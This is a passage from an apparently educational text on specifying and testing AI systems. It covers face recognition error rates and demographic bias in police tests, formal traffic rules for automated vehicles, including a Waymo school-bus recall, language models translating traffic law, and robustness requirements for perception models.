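A detective with a picture from a crime scene may want the system to apply no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, which a person then compares. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong and the false alert rate is 100 per cent by design. Safety then depends on the reviewer, whose mistakes the two error rates do not measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. In one case,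 police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

### How much testing a small rate needs

Suppose the requirement is a false match rate below one in a million, and a test produces no false matches at all. The number of comparisons determines how much that result is worth. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that the test has not ruled out with 95 per cent confidence:

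(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who wants to show that the error rate is below one in a million needs 3 million comparisons without an error. If one error occurs, reaching the same confidence takes about 4.7 million comparisons.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of people. A group of 2,450 contains 2,450 × 2,449 / 2 pairs, or just over 3 million. But each person appears in 2,449 of those pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent. If the network handles one man's face badly, he may produce a cluster of false matches, while a group that happens not to include anyone like him may produce none. The 3 million comparisons therefore contain much less information than 3 million comparisons between fresh pairs of strangers, and the 3/n rule gives too low a limit. The measured error rate also depends on which pairs are chosen. NIST compares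 people of similar age and the same sex and ethnicity, because many random pairs would be easy to tell apart.

### Standards and official tests

The international standard for such measurements is ISO/IEC 19795. Part 1 sets out the principles and the error rates, and Part 2 covers test methods, including the "technology evaluation", in which a laboratory runs software on stored images. The standard also distinguishes terms that suppliers often mix up. It uses "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" only for whole transactions, in which a person may have several attempts. A gate that allows three tries can therefore have a false reject rate lower than its false non-match rate.

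NIST runs the best-known technology evaluations. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST tests them free of charge on images the developers have never seen. To study demographic differences in searching, NIST used a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 people. It searched the database using 858,098 better-quality photographs from application offices, only some of which showed people in the database.

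Leading algorithms now do very well. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search it using later pictures of him. They ranked his portrait first even for some pictures taken in full profile. He lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of error. Suppliers advertise their places in the rankings, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did after NIST's latest search benchmark. But the order depends on the pictures. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists one product as fourth for police photographs and fifth for border photographs. NIST does not certify any of the products, and a ranking does not show whether even the best one is good enough for a particular street.

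#### One threshold, many false match rates

A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, but the resulting error rates can differ widely between groups. NIST reports an algorithm whose threshold gave a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, more than 400 times the nominal figure. The images were good frontal portraits, so bad photography does not explain the difference. NIST attributes it to training data that lack diversity and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise the rates.

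To predict false alerts, a tester then needs to know who is on the list and who walks past. For a passer-by from group i, with n_j people from group j on the list, the approximation becomes

false alert rate for group i ≈ Σ_j n_j × FMR_ij,

where FMR_ij is the rate at which the system confuses people from group i with people from group j. NIST gives a made-up example in which a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the system never confuses the sexes. About 20 per cent of searches for unlisted women return somebody, against 0.8 per cent for men, although women are the minority in the database. (The exact figure for women is 18 per cent, because 0.2 is no longer small.)

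Measured gaps can be this large. With one algorithm, NIST found a false alert rate for East Asian women about 200 times that for East European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave them more chances of a false match but explains only a small part of the gap. The size of the gap also varies between algorithms. After an adjustment for group size, the false match rate for West African women was about 60 times that for European women with one product and about four times with another.

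ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, requires testers to summarise such differences with two measures. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If three groups have a rate of 0.1 per cent and a fourth has 1.6 per cent, the geometric mean is 0.2 per cent and the ratio is 8. The ratio is undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. A group can easily have no errors in a small test.

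### Testing a police system

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight software used recordings from five police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022. Researchers had recruited 401 people, mostly through agencies for actors and extras and partly from the police cadets, to walk through the crowd. They were asked to pass the cameras ten times each, wearing a badge with a barcode. Staff scanned the badges on every round to establish the ground truth of who had passed and when.

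The laboratory used the software to compare the recordings with about 180,000 police custody photographs, drawn equally from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. It ran the comparison once with the recruits' own portraits added, to measure hits, and once without them, to measure false alerts. Both measurements used the same 3,988 walks. The laboratory discarded all alerts for members of the public, because nobody knew who they were.

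| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | Recruits who set them off | False alert rate with 180,000 images | Expected with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55, and news reports usually quote the results for that threshold, a hit rate of 89 per cent and one false alert in 5,700. The laboratory estimated the false alert rate by measuring 0.17 per cent with 180,000 images and dividing by ten, on the assumption that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list. As NIST's warning implies, this assumption holds for only some search algorithms.

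The seven false alerts at this threshold also show how dependence between trials increases the uncertainty. They came from an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman, and the group rates imply that the woman set off five of them on her ten walks. If the alerts had been independent, the standard error of the 0.17 per cent rate would have been about 0.07 percentage points. The laboratory, which averaged over people instead of walks, puts it at 0.13. At threshold 63, there were no false alerts in 3,988 walks with the long list, so the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 0.08 per cent. The real limit must be higher, because only 401 different people made those walks.

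The laboratory calls a system equitable if differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or of no consequence for the people affected. At threshold 55, hit rates ranged from 86 per cent for white men to 94 per cent for Black men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences in false alerts were not significant either, so the software passed. However, there were only seven false alerts, so the test could hardly have detected a difference between groups. The estimated false-alert rate for Black women at this threshold was 0.83 per cent with the long list, or 0.083 per cent with 18,000 images. The lower figure is just inside the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the standard error is as large as the estimate.

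At threshold 50 there was enough data, and the false alert rate was 2.67 per cent for Black women, 0.52 per cent for all recruits and zero for white people. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at this setting with a watchlist of 18,000, because the expected rate for Black women exceeded 1 in 1,000. It judged the same software, with the same threshold and faces, equitable with a watchlist of 1,800.

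### Removing one gap can open another

The laboratory had used the same recruits a few months earlier to test the software that searches the Police National Database, as described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The software, from Cognitec, takes still pictures and returns a list of candidates for officers to review. Without a threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory had to apply a threshold to see how the software treated people who were not in the database.

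| Group | Searches that wrongly returned somebody, threshold 0.8 | Hit rate, threshold 0.8 | Hit rate, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system finds nearly everyone it should, but false candidates arise overwhelmingly for Asian people and Black women. By ethnicity alone, the false-candidate rates were 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false candidate in the test but introduced a significant gap in hit rates, which were 98 per cent for Asian people, 91 per cent for white people and 87 per cent for Black people. A requirement that limits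 only false matches would favour 0.9 without accounting for this gap.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results gives a hit rate of over 99 per cent at the setting the police use, but does not name the setting. In the laboratory's figures, the hit rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the large differences in false candidates appear. The real database holds some 19 million images, about a hundred times as many as the test. The Home Office points out that trained staff and an investigating officer check every candidate, and it has bought a replacement algorithm.

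### What the rates leave undecided

Each rate above applies to a particular set of people, so a requirement that doesn't name a population is incomplete. A system might meet the requirement "a false match rate below one in 10,000" in a supplier's trials but miss it badly in a district where many residents are elderly women from West Africa. Testing each group separately multiplies the amount of testing needed, because the 3/n rule applies to each group. The laboratory recruited only 60 Black women.

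The pictures matter just as much. Grother says that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" with a recent leading algorithm if the person is in the database, the stored picture is not more than "X years old", nobody has manipulated the image and its quality stays within limits, but he doesn't specify X. With conditions this loose, a supplier could blame almost any failure on the picture. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports official tests in which poor automatic quality scores did not always predict a failed match, so a minimum score may not be a reliable limit.

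Conditions in the Corsight test made recognition easier. The recruits' portraits were taken on the same day as their walks, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old, and staff had asked the recruits not to look down at their phones. Hit rates still ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than that between demographic groups. University of Cambridge researchers later sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, with very few false alerts, and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. The software supplier and the threshold of 55 were the same as in the laboratory's headline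 result. It isn't clear from the published figures how much of the drop came from the cameras, the street or the way people walked, but a buyer who had required an 89 per cent hit rate would have needed to specify where the system had to achieve it.

Real operations cannot fill this gap, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. They do give some evidence about false alerts. Essex Police later reported 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches (Biometric Update, *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*). Taken at face value, the 3/n rule puts the false alert rate below about 1 in 118,000. But officers intervened after only 143 of the alerts, and a false alert that nobody follows up may never be discovered. A system can also have a low false alert rate and still achieve little. *London expands LFR despite weak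 results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

Wrong labels matter more as the required error rate gets smaller. If one of the 2,450 people in the earlier example is in the collection under two names, even a perfect recogniser fails a test that allows no false matches. Grother finds this problem in NIST's database of 12 million, where some of the highest scores between "different" people come from one person with two identities, and others come from twins and siblings. A tester can check each suspicious pair, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it inspected the false matches by eye, helped by the recruits' conspicuous lanyards. This is practical for 48 false alerts but would be much harder for a database of millions.

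Somebody also has to choose the threshold, which no test can determine. Grother describes it as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. NIST observes that owners often use the supplier's recommended threshold, which may be based on trials with a different mix of people. For the replacement police algorithm, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the initial settings are based on evidence from the laboratory and other sources, and that later changes are "operational policy" for the police to decide. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that UK Immigration Enforcement's own rules for live deployments include accuracy thresholds.

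NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alert rate. Raising the Corsight software's threshold from 55 to 63 removed the remaining false alerts in the test but lowered the hit rate from 89 to 83 per cent. The police would make fewer wrongful stops but miss about six more of every hundred wanted people who walked past. The College of Policing's figure of 1 in 1,000 is one judgement about how many wrongful stops are acceptable.

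## Writing driving rules that a program can check

Driving has no labelled right answers to count errors against, so engineers usually use a set of rules as the intermediate specification for "drive safely". Each rule covers one part of safe driving, such as keeping a safe distance or stopping at a stop sign. Engineers write each rule as a formula over quantities a computer can measure, mainly positions, speeds and times, so that a program can check a recorded or simulated drive against it.

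### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They based it on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They interpreted this duty as five rules on hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable accidents. The first rule leads to a minimum following distance.

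Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars do not collide even then. The calculation uses six quantities:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car accelerates during that time
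- b_r, the least the rear car brakes afterwards
- b_f, the most the front car brakes

A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The front car therefore travels v_f²/(2b_f). While responding, the rear car covers v_rρ at its original speed and another ½aρ² because it is accelerating. Its speed is then v_r + aρ, so it needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) to stop. The initial gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' distances:

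d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the stopping positions is enough as long as b_r is smaller than b_f, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is the slower one, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and front-car braking of up to 8 m/s², the terms are:

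| Term | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 20 m/s while responding | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Braking distance from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum following distance | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

A gap of 30 metres passes in one column and fails in the other. The formula is exact, but choosing its parameters still requires a judgement about what counts as "safe". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should set the values. If b_f were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which would require a gap of 68 metres in the first column and make normal traffic impossible. If b_f is too small, a front car may brake harder than the formula allows for.

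The front car's braking rate is an assumption about other drivers, but the developer must ensure that its own vehicle, the rear car, achieves the rate chosen for it. Choosing 6 m/s² allows the vehicle to follow more closely, but it must then brake at 6 m/s² or more when the gap becomes unsafe and the response time has passed. A tester can check this response separately from the distance, which is useful because a gap can become unsafe through no fault of the rear car, for example when another car cuts in.

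Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds in this way will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur in this part of the model. The proof holds for any permitted parameter values, so it does not help in choosing them.

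### What the IEEE standard settles

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, addressed such assumptions in its 2022 standard IEEE 2846. An overview of the standard by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. The standard lists the quantities for which developers must assume a limit in each of a set of common situations. For example, they must assume a maximum for how hard a road user ahead of the vehicle brakes, and for how fast a crossing pedestrian walks or runs.

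The standard leaves others to set the numbers, and the verification methods it suggests include no pass or fail criteria for a given situation. The working group found only two relevant numbers in existing regulations. One came from a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 instead of 8 in the example above adds 5 metres to both minimum distances.

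The group's review of published pedestrian speeds found an average of 1.5 m/s at one kind of crossing and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters in history. A vehicle designed to allow for 12.4 m/s would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it, but one that allowed for only 1.5 m/s would not be ready for a running child. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and validate such values. The IEEE working group warns on its page that following the document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

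### Rules about what happens over time

Many traffic rules depend on the order and duration of events, which a single distance formula cannot express. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what holds over time. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it for German motorway rules, drawing on the traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Slightly simplified, their safe-distance rule is:

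G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] cut_in_begins ⟹ safe_distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the past three seconds". The automated vehicle must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the past three seconds. Without this exception, the automated vehicle would break the rule when another vehicle cut in and made the gap too small.

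Each name in the formula needs its own definition. For the safe distance, Maierhofer and colleagues used an equation like the one above, but with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the following vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the one ahead. Two cars at 20 m/s then need a gap of only about 7 metres. Even so, only 63 per cent of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles kept the required distance, and 37 per cent obeyed all the rules the researchers tested. A vehicle that matches ordinary human driving may therefore not obey the written rules.

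Compliance figures can also be misleadingly high. Every recorded vehicle passed the rule about leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, because that rule applies only in congested or slow traffic and the recordings contained none. A vehicle automatically passes an "if … then" rule when the condition never arises, so a tester has to count how often the condition arose.

The formulas can also contain mistakes. The printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the vehicle is slowing down, then …", but it should be "the vehicle is slowing down and …". Taken literally, the printed version counts every car at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily. The program presumably used the intended version, since 95 per cent of vehicles passed.

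#### Scoring a near miss

A pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish a following distance that is ten centimetres too short from one that is thirty metres too short. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, by Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), notes that other researchers have used signal temporal logic to measure how well a vehicle satisfies a rule. For the distance rule, the score at each moment is the actual gap minus the required gap. Because the rule must hold at every moment, the score for the whole drive is the lowest of these scores. If they are 7, 3, −2 and 1 metres, the drive scores −2 metres, which means the gap was 2 metres too short at its worst point. When two conditions must both hold, the combined score is the lower of their scores, and when either is enough, it is the higher.

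Such scores help a program search for failures by repeatedly changing a simulated scene in whichever direction lowers the score. But a margin in metres is not directly comparable with one in seconds, so somebody has to choose a scale before combining them. Testers also need separate evidence to establish whether a lower score corresponds to what people consider worse driving.

### Encoding "without endangering"

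At a German junction, a driver without priority may enter only if doing so does not endanger a vehicle that has priority. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) turns this rule into a formula, which required several choices.

| Question | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Where can the two vehicles endanger each other? | Where their paths through the junction overlap |
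| How much time must separate them if the vehicle without priority goes first? | 1.0 second |
| How much time must separate them if it goes second? | 0.5 seconds |
| When has it made the other vehicle brake? | When the other vehicle is at most 15 metres behind it and slowing by at least 1 m/s² |

The researchers cite court decisions and legal commentary for the general approach, but list the numbers as "user-defined", and different numbers would change some verdicts. Under the last condition, a driver 16 metres behind who brakes hard does not count as having been forced to brake, but a driver 14 metres behind who slows to turn into a driveway does. The formulas also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and assume the vehicle has a clear view of the junction.

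Even a rule for stop signs requires such choices. The formula requires the vehicle to stop for three seconds within a metre of the line, where "stopped" means moving at 0.1 m/s or less. About 90 per cent of recorded vehicles satisfied the formula, but most of them never crossed a stop line with a sign, so compliance among those that did must have been lower. Some drivers rolled through, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

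A formal rule can leave some cases undecided. German law requires a following distance that is "generally" large enough to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, and the word allows for exceptions such as pulling away in a queue. One team, writing in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), worked with legal experts to produce two versions of the rule, one that detects only definite compliance and one that detects only definite violations. The second applies only if, among other things, neither vehicle is in a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. Cases that neither version detects remain undecided. This reduces coverage, but it avoids verdicts on cases that the lawyers could not settle in advance.

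### When rules conflict

A vehicle sometimes cannot obey every rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used to handle such conflicts. The method scores each possible drive on how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance. A *rulebook* then ranks the rules by importance.

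Suppose a parked lorry partly blocks a lane with a solid line on its left, and there is no oncoming traffic. Adapted to this case, one of their examples has four possible manoeuvres, where 1 means that the manoeuvre breaks the rule:

| Manoeuvre | Stays blocked | Too close to the lorry | Crosses the line | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wait behind the lorry | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| B. Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second shortest |
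| C. Cross the line and pass with enough room | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second longest |
| D. Cross the line and swing wider | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

The program compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first and uses each later rule only to break ties. If the order is blockage, clearance, line and length, the program eliminates A on blockage and B on clearance, then chooses C over D because C is shorter. If line ranks above clearance, it chooses B. If the lorry leaves no room inside the lane, B is impossible and the car crosses the line under either order. If line ranked above blockage, the car would instead wait behind the lorry indefinitely.

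Censi and colleagues also let rules be left unranked. If nobody ranks the clearance rule against the line rule, the rulebook accepts both B and C but still rejects A and D. A rulebook can therefore serve as an oracle even where several manoeuvres are acceptable. However, its verdicts are only as good as its rules, and rejecting A might be wrong if the lorry is about to leave.

A drawback of a strict ranking is that the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing the line, a car would cross the line to avoid falling one centimetre short of the required clearance. In another experiment, a simulated car could not avoid a collision. Swerving into the opposite lane would have reduced its speed at impact, but the collision would have been its fault. When the researchers ranked avoiding at-fault collisions above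 avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane, where it hit an oncoming vehicle.

NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, because engineers should not choose them alone.

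### Translating traffic law with language models

Writing hundreds of rules by hand for each country is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke's *TR2MTL* (2024) used one to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) lists German and international rules among TR2MTL's sources.

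Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 20 rules about solid white lines taken from German court decisions. It had to write each rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It got 12 rules right when it received 19 worked examples and translated directly, and 15 when the researchers instead told it to identify who does what, describe the road scene and only then write the code. The second method corrected four rules but got one wrong that the first had got right, a difference too small to show that it is generally better.

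Some of the errors would be hard to notice in a test report. One direct translation turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* left into a lane for traffic going straight ahead *and* left. None of the methods correctly translated the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. For vague phrases, the model tended to write a condition such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without defining a safe distance. That may be a faithful translation, but a program cannot run the check until somebody adds the definition. The model also handled timing poorly, which Prolog has no built-in way to express, and had difficulty determining which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

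*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to Chinese traffic law. The researchers first used it to identify which of 227 features of a traffic scene, such as a T-junction or a stop line, each legal provision concerns. Unaided, the model found 96 per cent of the relevant features, but only 19 per cent of the features it selected were relevant. After they trained a short prompt for each feature, it still found 95 per cent, and 76 per cent of its selections were relevant.

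The model then wrote requirements for 896 combinations of features. Jian and colleagues compared its wording with requirements written by people, using a score that is 1 when all the words match. The model scored 0.73 for things a vehicle must do and 0.77 for things it must not do. Unaided, it had scored 0.23 and 0.15. The score measures matching words rather than the share of rules that are correct, so "yield to trams" scores 0.67 against "yield to pedestrians", although a vehicle that followed it might hit somebody.

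The researchers also built a monitor from their method and used it at a competition for automated vehicles. It flagged 85 per cent of the 20 vehicles for crossing lane markings illegally and more than half for failing to give way properly. Experts confirmed its findings. The organisers had designed the 15 test situations to provoke violations, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. They do show that a program can apply translated rules to vehicles on a real road.

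Other systems use a formal rule to check a language model. *SanDRA* (2025) has a model propose driving decisions and uses reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could go, to keep those decisions safe. This kind of check can stop a bad proposal from becoming a bad manoeuvre, but it would not catch a mistake in translating the rule into formal terms.

### A clear rule and a stopped school bus

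Many failures involve laws that are clear. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In December 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped or slowed for such buses and then driven past them. According to Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the vehicles had a feature to stop them obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. Some vehicles then classified themselves as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off.

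NHTSA's report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, before it decided on the recall, so that the software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. In a rulebook, this would change the order of two rules. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools.

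A checkable rule could have helped here. For example:

G( near(vehicle, bus) ∧ stop_signals_on(bus) ⟹ ¬passes(vehicle, bus) )

The G matters because a test that checked only whether the vehicle stopped would have passed some of the faulty drives. Developers could run the check on every new release, including those that change only the prediction software. But the check would have found the fault only if a test scene kept the vehicle waiting in circumstances where it would decide it was in the way, and the law does not contain such scenes.

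The formula also depends on a person or system correctly determining that the signals are on. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, another Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The US accident investigation agency NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that the vehicle sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out.

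A monitor that relied on the worker's answer would have recorded no violation, because it would have evaluated the rule's condition as false. Cameras on the bus recorded what had happened. To catch this kind of failure, a tester therefore needs evidence about the bus from a source other than the vehicle or its remote staff.

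## Setting requirements for the perception component

The perception component of a driverless vehicle must supply the list of objects and their positions that rules about following distances or stopped school buses depend on. Nobody can specify this component completely, but engineers can specify part of what it must do. For example, they can require it to keep the label of a single image stable, or limit how many video frames may pass without it detecting a stopped car.

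### Small changes to a labelled image

The simplest formal requirement is for an image classifier f, a program that gives each image one label. Take an image x that people have labelled y. *Local robustness* requires the classifier to give that label to every image x′ that differs from x by at most a small amount ε:

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x′) = y

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is a distance between the two images, treated as lists of brightness values. It might be the largest change to any single value, or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, it may also vary slightly, so the version in slides by the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia has two tolerances, ε and δ.

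The formula specifies the expected label for every image within the distance, so nobody has to label those images. A program can search for an image that breaks the requirement, and for some networks another program can prove that none exists.

However, the formula is a poor definition of "recognise". A camera image might be 900 pixels wide and 256 high, with values from 0 to 255 for each of three colours. Raising every value by 10 makes the picture slightly brighter and changes it by a Euclidean distance of about 8,300. If a distant traffic light covers five by five pixels, turning it from pure red to pure green changes the picture by only about 1,800. Any ε large enough to cover the harmless change also covers the important one, so the classifier would not be allowed to change its answer from "red" to "green".

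Measuring distance by the largest single change would separate these two cases but fail on others. One white snowflake would count as a bigger change than a thin grey haze over the whole scene. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night may differ from the background by only a few brightness levels, so a change smaller than ε can erase the person, and the classifier would still have to report a pedestrian. In face recognition, two photographs of the same woman taken a second apart will usually differ by far more than ε if she has turned her head, so the formula doesn't cover them, even though the system is meant to match such pairs.

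### Changes that people can see through

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, observed that nobody had systematically defined what counts as a "small" change to an image. They proposed basing the limit on human vision. A requirement would specify a kind of change, the range within which people still recognise the object, and what should happen to each output. For example, if the image shifts 20 pixels to the right, the box around a car should shift with it, but the label "car" and the size of the box should stay the same.

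They tried this on YOLOv4, an object detector, by adding random noise that should be invisible to people, by a formula's estimate of human vision. The detector then misclassified a road sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had previously missed. The noise had a variance of 0.001, and the formula's limit for invisible noise in this picture was 0.067. That limit looks too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise at the limit typically changes brightness by about a quarter of the full range, which most people would notice.

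Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced such assumptions with an experiment. They first needed a scale for how much a picture had changed. The setting in an image editor would not do, because the same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to see. Their measure of *visual change* is

Δ_v = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise Δ_v = 1 − VIF.

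Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of an original image's visual information survives in an altered copy. It gives 1 for a copy as good as the original and values near 0 for a badly degraded one.

The researchers wrote two classes of requirement using this scale:

- *Correctness-preservation* requires the model's accuracy on changed images with Δ_v ≤ t_c to be at least its accuracy on the originals. The tester needs to know the correct labels.
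- *Prediction-preservation* requires the share of images that keep their original label, for changes with Δ_v ≤ t_p, to be at least the share for the very mildest changes. The tester only compares the model's own answers, so no correct labels are needed.

A model can pass one requirement and fail the other. In a small illustration, the classifier ResNet50 correctly labelled one of three photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy was a third on both sets, so it passed on correctness. It kept its original label for all three mild changes but for only five of the six changes overall, so it failed on prediction. Because each model is compared with itself, a classifier that is wrong two-thirds of the time can meet the correctness requirement by being no worse on altered pictures.

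#### Measuring the human limits

To find t_c and t_p, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern between pictures reduced the lingering effect of the previous one. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

The researchers started with 50 image changes available in two image-processing libraries, used a hazard checklist for computer vision to keep those relevant to safety, and chose eight. For each, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 answers. They then sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change and looked for the point where people's performance showed a statistically significant drop.

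| Change to the photograph | Limit for accuracy, t_c | Limit for keeping the same answer, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
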